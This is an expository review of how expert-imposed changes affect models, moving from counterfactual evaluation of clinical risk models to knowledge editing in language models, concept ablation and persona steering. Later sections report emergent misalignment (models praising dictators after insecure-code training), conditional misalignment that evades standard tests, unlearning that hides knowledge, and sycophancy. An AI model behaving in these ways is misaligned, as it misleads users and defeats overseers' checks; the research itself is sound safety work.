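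Both experiments show that some rules experts could impose would make a model perform worse. They also offer a good way to catch clerical mistakes, such as a scale with the worst category coded as 1. But the drop in performance from reversing an association's direction measures how strongly the records support that direction, so it can't settle a disagreement about whether to trust the records.

In the bladder data, ranking patients by stage in the direction the guidelines recommend gives an AUC of about 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the opposite direction. The guidelines' direction therefore looks wrong on this test. But if stronger treatment produced the pattern, that direction is still correct for patients who don't get the treatment. Similarly, the rule that asthma lowers risk would have scored well on the pneumonia records. The experts' direction is most likely to fail the test when confounding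 by care is strong, which is also when the hospital most needs to know what would happen under different care.

A small loss in performance isn't conclusive either. On the Polish data, the loss from imposing the reversed directions was only 1.6 times the loss from imposing the expected ones. The records may have contained little evidence about many of those directions, so most of the loss may have come from requiring each curve to only rise or only fall.

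### A correct model that fails the test

An ordinary accuracy test can even give the wrong model a higher score. In the invented blood-test example, the risks of death without treatment were 20% for a result of 3 and 30% for a result of 5, but the recorded death rates were 18% and 13.8%. Suppose equal numbers of patients have each result, and one model correctly predicts the untreated risks while another predicts the recorded rates. On the hospital's records, the first model has an AUC of 0.46, which is worse than guessing, and the second has an AUC of 0.54.

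A doctor deciding whether to withhold treatment should still use the first model. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in child welfare. Hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they want to know how likely a family is to be reported again if nobody investigates. A model that predicts this correctly will seem to exaggerate the risk for families whom an investigation helped.

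Even if a constrained and an unconstrained model have the same AUC on the records, either one could be much better at predicting what happens when treatment changes. Testing at other hospitals won't show which one is better if doctors there follow the same guidelines. Abbas and colleagues held out groups of the trial's 51 sites in turn, and both versions of their model scored 0.721. This is useful evidence that the models generalize to new sites, but all the sites followed the same trial protocol. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that even good results in external validation don't guarantee that decisions based on a model will help patients.

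### Scoring a model under a different treatment

Researchers can sometimes use existing records to estimate how well a model would have predicted if everyone had received the same treatment. In the blood-test example, doctors left 80 of every 100 patients with a result of 3 untreated, and 16 of those 80 died. They left only 10 of every 100 patients with a result of 5 untreated, and 3 of those 10 died. To represent all 100 patients in each group, each untreated patient with a result of 3 counts as 1.25 people, and each with a result of 5 counts as 10. The weighted deaths are then 20 and 30, which match the true untreated risks. With these weights, the correct model's AUC rises from 0.46 to 0.57, and the other model's falls from 0.54 to 0.43.

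The ranking of the two models has reversed, but half the evidence now comes from ten patients, three of whom died. If only one of them had died, the comparison would have favoured the wrong model. The weights are also correct only if doctors used the blood test alone to decide whom to treat.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extended this method to patients who may start or stop treatment at any time. They stop counting a patient's follow-up when the patient departs from the treatment plan in question, and give more weight to similar patients who kept to it. In simulations where the method's assumptions held, it recovered the models' true performance, while using only the patients who followed the plan gave misleading results. When the researchers broke the assumptions, the weighted estimates were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were closer to the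 truth than the simpler method's.

They then applied it to 43,190 Americans waiting for a liver transplant, to predict death or removal from the waiting list because of worsening health. Their model put the average three-year risk at 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. On a measure similar to AUC, it scored 0.749 at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant, which is fairly good, but 0.561 at ranking them by their risk with one, which is only slightly better than guessing. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, which matters because a surgeon allocating a donated liver needs to know both risks.

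A hospital could use the same approach to compare an edited or constrained model with the original. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) shows how to estimate a model's performance under a changed treatment, however the model was built and even if it has the wrong form. Coston and colleagues combine weighting with a second model that predicts outcomes, and their estimate is right if either the weights or the second model is right. Both methods need records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

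Researchers seldom check how well models predict risk under a chosen treatment. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that made such predictions, none of which had assessed their performance. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* describes a different method, adapted from research on statins, which estimates how long each person would have gone without the outcome under a different treatment. Researchers can then use the usual accuracy measures, but the estimates depend on an assumed treatment effect. If the model under test uses the same assumption, a mistake in it could go unnoticed.

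Weighting can't help with the decision to send pneumonia patients home, because the records contain no patients treated at home. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, warns that evaluation from past records can fail catastrophically when a model has to extrapolate beyond the treatments in those records. If doctors in the bladder trial mostly followed its recommendations, its records will also contain few patients with the most serious tumours who received the weaker drug.

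### Trials that could settle a disagreement

Random assignment helps only if it applies to the treatment in dispute. BOXIT randomly assigned patients to either the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib or a placebo, but it did not randomly assign BCG. Abbas and colleagues stress that the reversal appeared in a clean, well-run trial, but that trial is no better evidence of BCG's effect on serious tumours than careful hospital records would be.

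An older trial that did randomize the relevant treatment could be more useful. *The risks of risk assessment* suggests reanalysing such trials to estimate how patients would have fared under a decision rule based on predicted risk. For instance, if a constrained model recommends BCG for a group of patients and the unconstrained model doesn't, researchers could compare the patients in that group who were randomly assigned BCG with those who weren't, provided the trial included enough of them.

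Otherwise, the strongest test is a new randomized trial of the model itself. To choose between two models, researchers can randomize only the patients for whom the models recommend different decisions, which requires far fewer participants. In an invented example, two models disagree about 5% of patients, whose risk of death is 20% under one model's decision and 8% under the other's, while everyone else has a 10% risk either way. A trial randomizing all patients between the models would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomizing only the disputed patients would take about 130 in each group, although researchers would have to screen about 5,000 people to find them.

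Doctors could ethically run such a trial only if they were unsure which decision was better. They might be unsure about giving a milder or shorter course of drugs for some bladder tumours, but they were not unsure about sending home people with both asthma and pneumonia.

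## What happens when people edit facts in a language model

Deleting the asthma curve from a GAM removes asthma's contribution and leaves every other curve unchanged. A language model has no separate part for each fact. It is a neural network that predicts the next word, and the weights it uses to complete a sentence about Seattle also help it complete sentences about other subjects. Retraining the network to correct one mistake is expensive, so researchers have developed model editing, which changes some of the weights directly to alter a stored fact. They usually check that the edited model gives the new answer, still gives it when someone rewords the question, and answers unrelated questions as before.

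### How ROME rewrites a fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built to test a theory about where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they first ran a model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

In the first run, they recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each word. Next they added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which usually made the model predict the wrong city. Then they repeated the noisy run but restored the activations at one word and one layer to their original values. If this made "Seattle" likely again, those activations carried information about the fact.

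The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring one middle layer at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each word separately, mattered more there than attention, which moves information between words.

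Meng and colleagues therefore treated one matrix of feed-forward weights, W, as a store that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk = v. The key is the list of numbers the layer computes at the end of a subject's name. The value is the list it passes on, from which later layers produce facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers get its key k\* by averaging over short texts that end with the name. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, they replace W with

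Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix that summarizes the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is "rank one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now returns the new value for the Space Needle. For any other key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

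The values of other subjects therefore move in the same direction, by a fraction that depends on how much their keys overlap with k\*. Suppose C is the identity matrix, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and another landmark's key is (0.6, 0.8). The other landmark gets 60% of the change, so the model might place it in Paris too. Real keys have thousands of entries, so there is more room to keep them apart, and the formula minimizes the total disturbance to ordinary keys, but the side effect is zero only for keys that don't overlap with k\*.

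To measure such side effects, the researchers compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as one that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer still had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which briefly trains the model on the new statement, reduced that figure to 40.4%. In the Curie example, two other editing methods also changed the model's answer for the physicist Robert Millikan to medicine, but ROME did not.

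ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced an extension, MEMIT, that handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error, so it can balance many new facts against the old ones. Both methods store a fact in one direction only, so someone who edits "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" has to edit "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

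By 2026 researchers mostly used ROME and MEMIT as baselines or as parts of newer methods. One widely used successor, AlphaEdit (2025), allows only edits that don't change the layer's output for a sample of existing keys.

### Finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

ROME's design assumes that people should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact by restoring activations, as Meng and colleagues had done, and then tried editing it at several layers.

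At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The researchers also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

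On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Each layer adds information to what earlier layers have computed, so Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. The old fact may still be in the network but outweighed by the new one. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor has found the source of the old answer.

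### Facts that should change together

Editing one fact should also change some others. If the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also changes leagues and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects and introduce tests for them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*.

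One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince should then also be Carminowe's sibling. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the answer to a question about the siblings of the label's founder should now include Carminowe. Prince's mother should stay the same, and Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.

The researchers counted only successful edits, and only related questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, the methods that change weights averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. They did well when a question used another name for the same subject, but much worse when it asked about a logical consequence of the edit. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

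In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, the model kept its old answer in only 20.5%. In 45% it gave no real answer, writing something like "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong or irrelevant one. The edits had disturbed related facts without updating them correctly.

Cohen and colleagues tested a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could apparently work out more consequences from a fact in its prompt than from one that ROME had written into a layer. But a person or a search program has to supply the right facts with every question.

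### Why the early scores were too high

Editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time on the standard tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods more realistically. They took questions that a Llama 2 chat model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again. The average success rate was 38.5%.

Harder questions were only a small part of the reason. On ZsRE, an older dataset, the average score across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when the researchers changed only how they tested the edits. The standard tests used the same wording for the edit and the question, and gave credit for partly correct answers. They also used teacher forcing, which replaces each word the model produces with the correct one before the model produces the next. And they cut off the output at the length of the right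 answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model began with the intended answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd." In one experiment, letting the model finish its answers reduced ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model. The average success rate was 9.3%, and most of that came from a constrained form of fine-tuning, which scored 40.5%. GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate module, preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the edited facts right.

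Newer methods do better, although their success also depends on how people ask. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They compared AlphaEdit with two other recent methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. First they let the model answer freely, without teacher forcing, and then they offered it the old and new answers as options in a multiple-choice question. They also edited the same facts to a false answer and back again:

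| Method | New answer, free text | New answer, multiple choice | Multiple choice after editing away and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 34.2% |

The researchers call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from a list. AlphaEdit mostly avoided this, but it disturbed unrelated answers more than the other two methods did, and the model's scores on general tests fell as the edits accumulated.

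A low score doesn't prove that the old fact is intact, because choosing from a list is a different task from the one the editors optimized for. But users will also ask about a fact in ways the editor didn't plan for. The last column matters to anyone who might later want to undo an edit. A doctor who regrets editing a GAM can put the old curve back, but a second edit to a language model may not undo the first, so someone who regrets editing one should go back to a saved copy of the weights.

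### Damage from repeated edits

Edits can also harm abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four methods on three models and eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarizing and dialogue. Performance tended to fall as the number of edits grew. With one method, a single edit reduced performance to nearly zero on all eight tasks. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT also damaged neighbouring facts and earlier edits when applied one fact at a time.

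Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, offer an explanation based on how far the weights drift. If each edit ignores the ones before it, every edit can push the weights by a similar amount, and the total change after t edits can grow in proportion to t. AlphaEdit and similar methods take earlier edits into account, which shrinks the largest possible push from the t-th edit to roughly 1/t of the first. The total is then at most proportional to

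1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t ≤ 1 + log t

After 10,000 edits the right-hand side is about 10. That is far less than 10,000, but it has no upper limit. Drift was much smaller if researchers inserted all the facts in one batch, but new facts don't arrive all at once. Liu and colleagues therefore derived an update that, after each edit, gives the same weights as a single batch containing every fact so far. It compares each new fact with the original weights instead of the already edited ones, and keeps a running summary of all the keys. The total change then stays below a fixed limit however many edits follow. (The match with batch editing is exact only if changes to one layer don't affect the edits planned for another.)

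In tests on a Llama 3 model, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed by 2,000 edits. With the new update, MEMIT made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, another language model, and the model still gave the new answer for 91.3% of the CounterFact statements. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. These results are strong evidence that many edits need not ruin a model.

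It doesn't show that the edits changed only what people intended. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to only 49% of reworded prompts, and its score for keeping other answers unchanged was 8.8%. The edits may not fully explain that low score, since unedited models can also do badly on such measures. On ZsRE, the model scored higher, with 84.5% on reworded questions and 37.2% on unrelated ones.

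Gu, Xu and colleagues reduced the side effects of editing by keeping only the part of each edit that changes weights most relative to their original size, while preserving over 94% of editing performance. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) argue that editing methods overfit to the wording of the edit. They add training on which answers to prefer, repeat earlier edits along the way, and report that new facts carry over to other questions significantly better. LightEdit, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), leaves the original weights unchanged.

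Long series of edits remain difficult for some new methods. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes RoSE, a method that outperformed its rivals for up to 20 edits in a row on a Llama 3.1 model. By 40 edits, its overall score had fallen from 67.3% to 59.2%.

### An edit as a change of belief

Even if a method made every requested change perfectly, someone would still have to specify the changes. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that philosophers have struggled with this problem for decades. They call it belief revision, the question of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs when they learn something new.

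Suppose an editor tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The edit doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. An edit also usually comes without a source or supporting evidence, so it is unclear how much the model should change related beliefs. The model may not even have a single set of beliefs to revise, because it learns from many authors who disagree and may imitate different ones in different contexts.

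To get cases with definite right answers, the researchers built an artificial world from about 100,000 facts in Wikidata, an online database. In this world, where people studied affects what they are likely to do for a living. They trained a small language model on sentences about it and compared its edited answers with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates every probability by the rules of probability theory. The reasoner calculates a person's likely occupation by averaging over the places where they might have studied:

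P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school), summing over schools

Take an invented person, Ana, who the model is 95% sure went to a school of architecture, with the other 5% on a medical school. Suppose 1% of the architecture school's graduates are doctors, compared with 80% of the medical school's. An edit then swaps the two probabilities for where Ana studied. The probability that Ana is a doctor should change as follows:

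before: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 5%

after: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 80% ≈ 76%

If 70% of the architecture school's graduates are architects and 1% of the medical school's are, changing Ana's school from the first to the second should lower the probability that she is an architect from about 67% to 4%. A model that learns the new school but still calls Ana an architect has not updated what follows from the edit.

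In one edit, Hase and colleagues gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not make the change in occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed the answer to a related question, the model stated the new fact correctly 100% of the time but answered the related question correctly 1% of the time. The model had only 83 million weights, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

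The right answer is so clear here partly because, in the world the researchers built, the program that writes the sentences draws a person's occupation afresh each time it mentions one, from those common among graduates of their school. In real life, a biographer who discovers that a working architect went to medical school has no reason to start calling them a doctor. The same edit should have different consequences depending on why the two facts go together, and the edited sentence doesn't include that information.

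### What an expert prior leaves open

Doctors who override the asthma rule have the same problem. Their prior is that asthma shouldn't lower the risk of death, but that doesn't settle whether or how to change the curves for chronic lung disease and chest pain. An editor who thinks early, aggressive care explains the lower risk has a reason to change all three curves, but if asthma itself protects people, the other two may need no change.

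When someone edits one curve in a GAM, the other curves stay the same unless the editor changes them too. Someone who edits a language model's weights has less control, because the edit may alter related facts that were correct or fail to update those that should change with it.

The comparison with medicine is limited because people who edit language models usually know what the new answer should be, either from looking it up or from choosing a false one on purpose. An insurer has good reason to keep the asthma term, but nobody needs a model to keep naming a company's former chief executive as the current one. Failed edits are therefore evidence about the editing tools, not about whether experts are right to distrust an association. ROME also relies on a named subject as the key, and Meng and colleagues did not test it on numerical or logical knowledge, which a relation between asthma and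 risk would resemble more closely.

*CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editing methods to a language model's moral judgements about actions. This is closer to a real dispute, because people can disagree about which judgement is correct. A successful edit therefore shows only that the model now gives the answer its editor wanted.

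## What happens when people remove concepts they judge irrelevant

Doctors who override the asthma rule look at what a model relies on and decide that part of it shouldn't count, rather than correcting a stored fact. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, now do this with neural networks by looking for the concepts a network uses and removing those they judge irrelevant or harmful.

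### Finding concepts in a network

Each curve in a GAM comes with a label. A language model's activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and a single number in the list often means nothing to a person. To find something more readable, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and its f measures how strongly that direction is present in the current text. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is the part of x that the sum leaves out. Training penalizes both a large ε and a large total of the f's, so most of the f's are zero and a few directions account for each activation. Researchers call these directions features, although nobody recorded them the way a hospital records age.

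People label the autoencoder's features by looking at the passages where each feature is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. To learn what a feature does, they can ablate it, which means setting its coefficient, f, to zero while the network runs. Suppose the activation for a biography is 3 × "female" + 2 × "medicine" + a remainder. Ablating "female" leaves 2 × "medicine" + the remainder, and any change in the network's answer shows how much it relied on the "female" feature.

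### Nurses and professors

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used ablation to correct a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. The classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. The researchers trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

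Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much the classifier's accuracy depends on each feature. This produced a list of 67 features. The researchers inspected all of them and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote words associated with women in women's biographies. They ablated those 55, and in a further version they also retrained the classifier on the original one-sided data. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the balanced data:

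| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on one-sided data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its answers would match gender about 50% of the time. Ablation brought the classifier close to that rate, and with retraining it did about as well as the one trained on balanced data. Retraining didn't teach it to use gender again, even though gender still predicted every answer in the biographies used for retraining.

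An accuracy test on more biographies like the training ones would have made the edit look harmful. The figures in the table imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, the only people in its training data, and about 24% of the time on everyone else. Ablation lowered accuracy on the training groups to about 92% but raised it on everyone else to about 84%. A hospital that tested an edited asthma curve on its own patients would likewise conclude that the edit did damage.

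The researchers' judgement also compared well with a statistical method of choosing features. They used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to the classifier's use of gender. Ablating these gave the same overall accuracy as ablating the features chosen by judgement, 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%.

### What the balanced data proved

Marks and colleagues made their edit without data on male nurses or female professors, but they needed such data to show that it had worked. A hospital can delete an asthma term just as easily, but it has no records of asthmatics treated at home on which to check the result.

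The researchers also knew what was wrong with their classifier, because they had created the problem by leaving two of the four groups out of training. They present SHIFT as a way to remove signals that nobody knew about in advance, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because the people judging the features already knew to look for gender. A doctor reading a list of risk factors, by contrast, doesn't know which of them, if any, reflects treatment.

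Removing the gender features entirely was the right correction because the researchers wanted gender to have no effect. Doctors believe asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so giving asthma no effect would still contradict their judgment.

Even gender is irrelevant only for some purposes. Most nurses are women, so a classifier meant to guess the professions of people in general would make fewer mistakes if it used gender. Marks and colleagues write that "the problem with unintended signals is that they are unintended", however well they predict. Whether to use gender therefore depends on what people want the classifier for, just as an insurer and a hospital have different purposes in the asthma case. Studying the network more closely can't settle that choice. People could disagree about what to do with the asthma weight in the 1990s logistic regression even though it was a single labelled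 number.

### Blocking a concept during training

Researchers have also tried to stop a network from learning to use a concept at all. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad bad behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. One explanation is that the model treats the bad code as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author on unrelated questions too.

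Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the steps. Researchers fine-tune the model once and compare its activations before and after. They look for the main directions in which the activations changed, or for autoencoder features that changed, and a person picks out those that represent the unwanted concept. Then they repeat the fine-tuning while removing the chosen directions from every activation h:

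h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. For example, with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), the overlap is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 times the direction from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no overlap with the direction. The researchers stop removing the directions after training. Since the model learned its task without the concept, what it learned should not depend on that concept.

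Removing concepts during training is a constraint in the same sense as monotonicity, because the rest of the network adapts to it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold on two models, but needs people to interpret the features. The study also found that in most cases a simpler remedy, stopping the fine-tuning early, avoided emergent misalignment completely and kept over 90% of the model's performance on the task. Early stopping didn't work for training on reckless medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task.

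Nadaf had a similar difficulty with a model with 14 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described beforehand as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in its activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

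But the model also stopped learning what the training was meant to teach. Its score for giving the narrow kind of bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf suggests that the disposition these directions represent may already include giving reckless advice in one subject. A model that Nadaf fine-tuned on harmless data under the same restriction learned its task fully, so the restriction didn't prevent learning in general. The result shows that a harmful concept and the intended task can overlap so much that people can't remove the concept without losing the task.

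Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, managed to keep more of the task. They chose 20 autoencoder features by experiment instead of by reading them. Strengthening a chosen feature had to make a normal model misaligned, and weakening it had to make a misaligned model behave better. They then fine-tuned the model to minimize

training error + λ × average of Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the activation of feature k and zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model. (For features that misalignment weakens instead of strengthening, they reversed the sign.) Like the penalty for breaking a monotonicity rule, this term is zero unless training pushes a feature in the forbidden direction, and λ sets how much a violation costs.

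On bad financial advice, a λ of 1,000 cut the share of misaligned answers from 40% to 21% with hardly any loss of quality. A λ of 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Across six other subjects, penalizing the same 20 features at an intermediate λ reduced misalignment by 93% on average, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherent answers and a 4% drop in performance on the intended task. Penalizing random features reduced misalignment much less or not at all.

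### When the behaviour comes back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for only one pass through the data in those tests. When they continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It returned even when they kept all the later layers fixed, so it didn't depend on those layers learning to get around the block. Replacing the blocked layer's activations with the original model's removed the misalignment again, so the signal was already present at that layer. They searched the layer again and found other features that could produce misalignment, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower.

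An effect removed from a language model can therefore return through other features, as it can through wheezing in a model that omits asthma. This is harder to prevent in a language model because nobody can list the possible proxies in advance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the new proxies only after the bad behaviour had returned and they could measure it. If an effect of treatment returned in a hospital's model, the hospital's accuracy figures would probably improve, so they would not reveal the problem.

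Removing a concept after training was less effective in Nadaf's experiments. Removing the same directions from an already misaligned model's activations while it wrote its answers eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited the weights so that they could no longer write along those directions, but adding the directions artificially brought the misalignment back at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. These experiments used only one model, and Nadaf didn't test every way of editing the weights.

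A behaviour can also seem gone because the test doesn't trigger it. Betley and colleagues found that broad misalignment largely disappeared if users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on such data that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the test questions had a similar educational framing. Training models to forget dangerous knowledge has a similar weakness. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

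### Steering a model's character

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues described persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). People can suppress a trait by subtracting its vector while the model writes. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which Chen and colleagues call preventative steering. Adding an unwanted trait this way can keep the model from learning it, because if the vector already supplies the trait, training doesn't have to build it into the weights.

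Nadaf cites an experiment that supports this reasoning. Steering a model away from a bad persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the steering. The experiment had one run per condition, but it suggests that pushing a model in the direction an expert wants can strengthen the opposite tendency.

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models they fine-tuned on sycophantic or hallucinating answers. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they increased the steering, but it only partly suppressed the traits. Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they had learned. At the strongest setting, they still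 scored 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination.

Subtracting the vectors while the model wrote brought the scores below 6%. The answers stayed coherent in five of the six cases, but suppressing hallucination in one model reduced coherence to 40%. Tang and colleagues applied this steering to the original models, which had never learned the traits and scored at most 34% to begin with, so these figures don't show that steering afterwards works better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared blocking features with both approaches on models with emergent misalignment and found that blocking gave a better balance of safety and task performance than either.

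Tang and colleagues also measured whether the models refused harmful requests, which the vectors weren't supposed to affect. With the strongest steering against hallucination, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% in one model, from 72% to 4% in another and from 91% to 6% in the largest. Hallucination itself changed much less. The training data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may mostly have undone that damage. But steering against sycophancy raised the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one test, although another test showed no change.

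Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The larger ones suggest that "hallucination" only partly describes what that vector does. Its biggest effect was on neither hallucination nor MMLU, so checking only those two would have missed it.

### How well people can read a network

Anyone who removes a concept by hand has to identify it correctly. Marks and colleagues tried to repeat SHIFT with individual neurons instead of autoencoder features, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. Since 2026, several researchers have argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than this attempt suggested.

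In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and says the exact number depends on what counts as one job. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that researchers can describe a model's computations about as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features.

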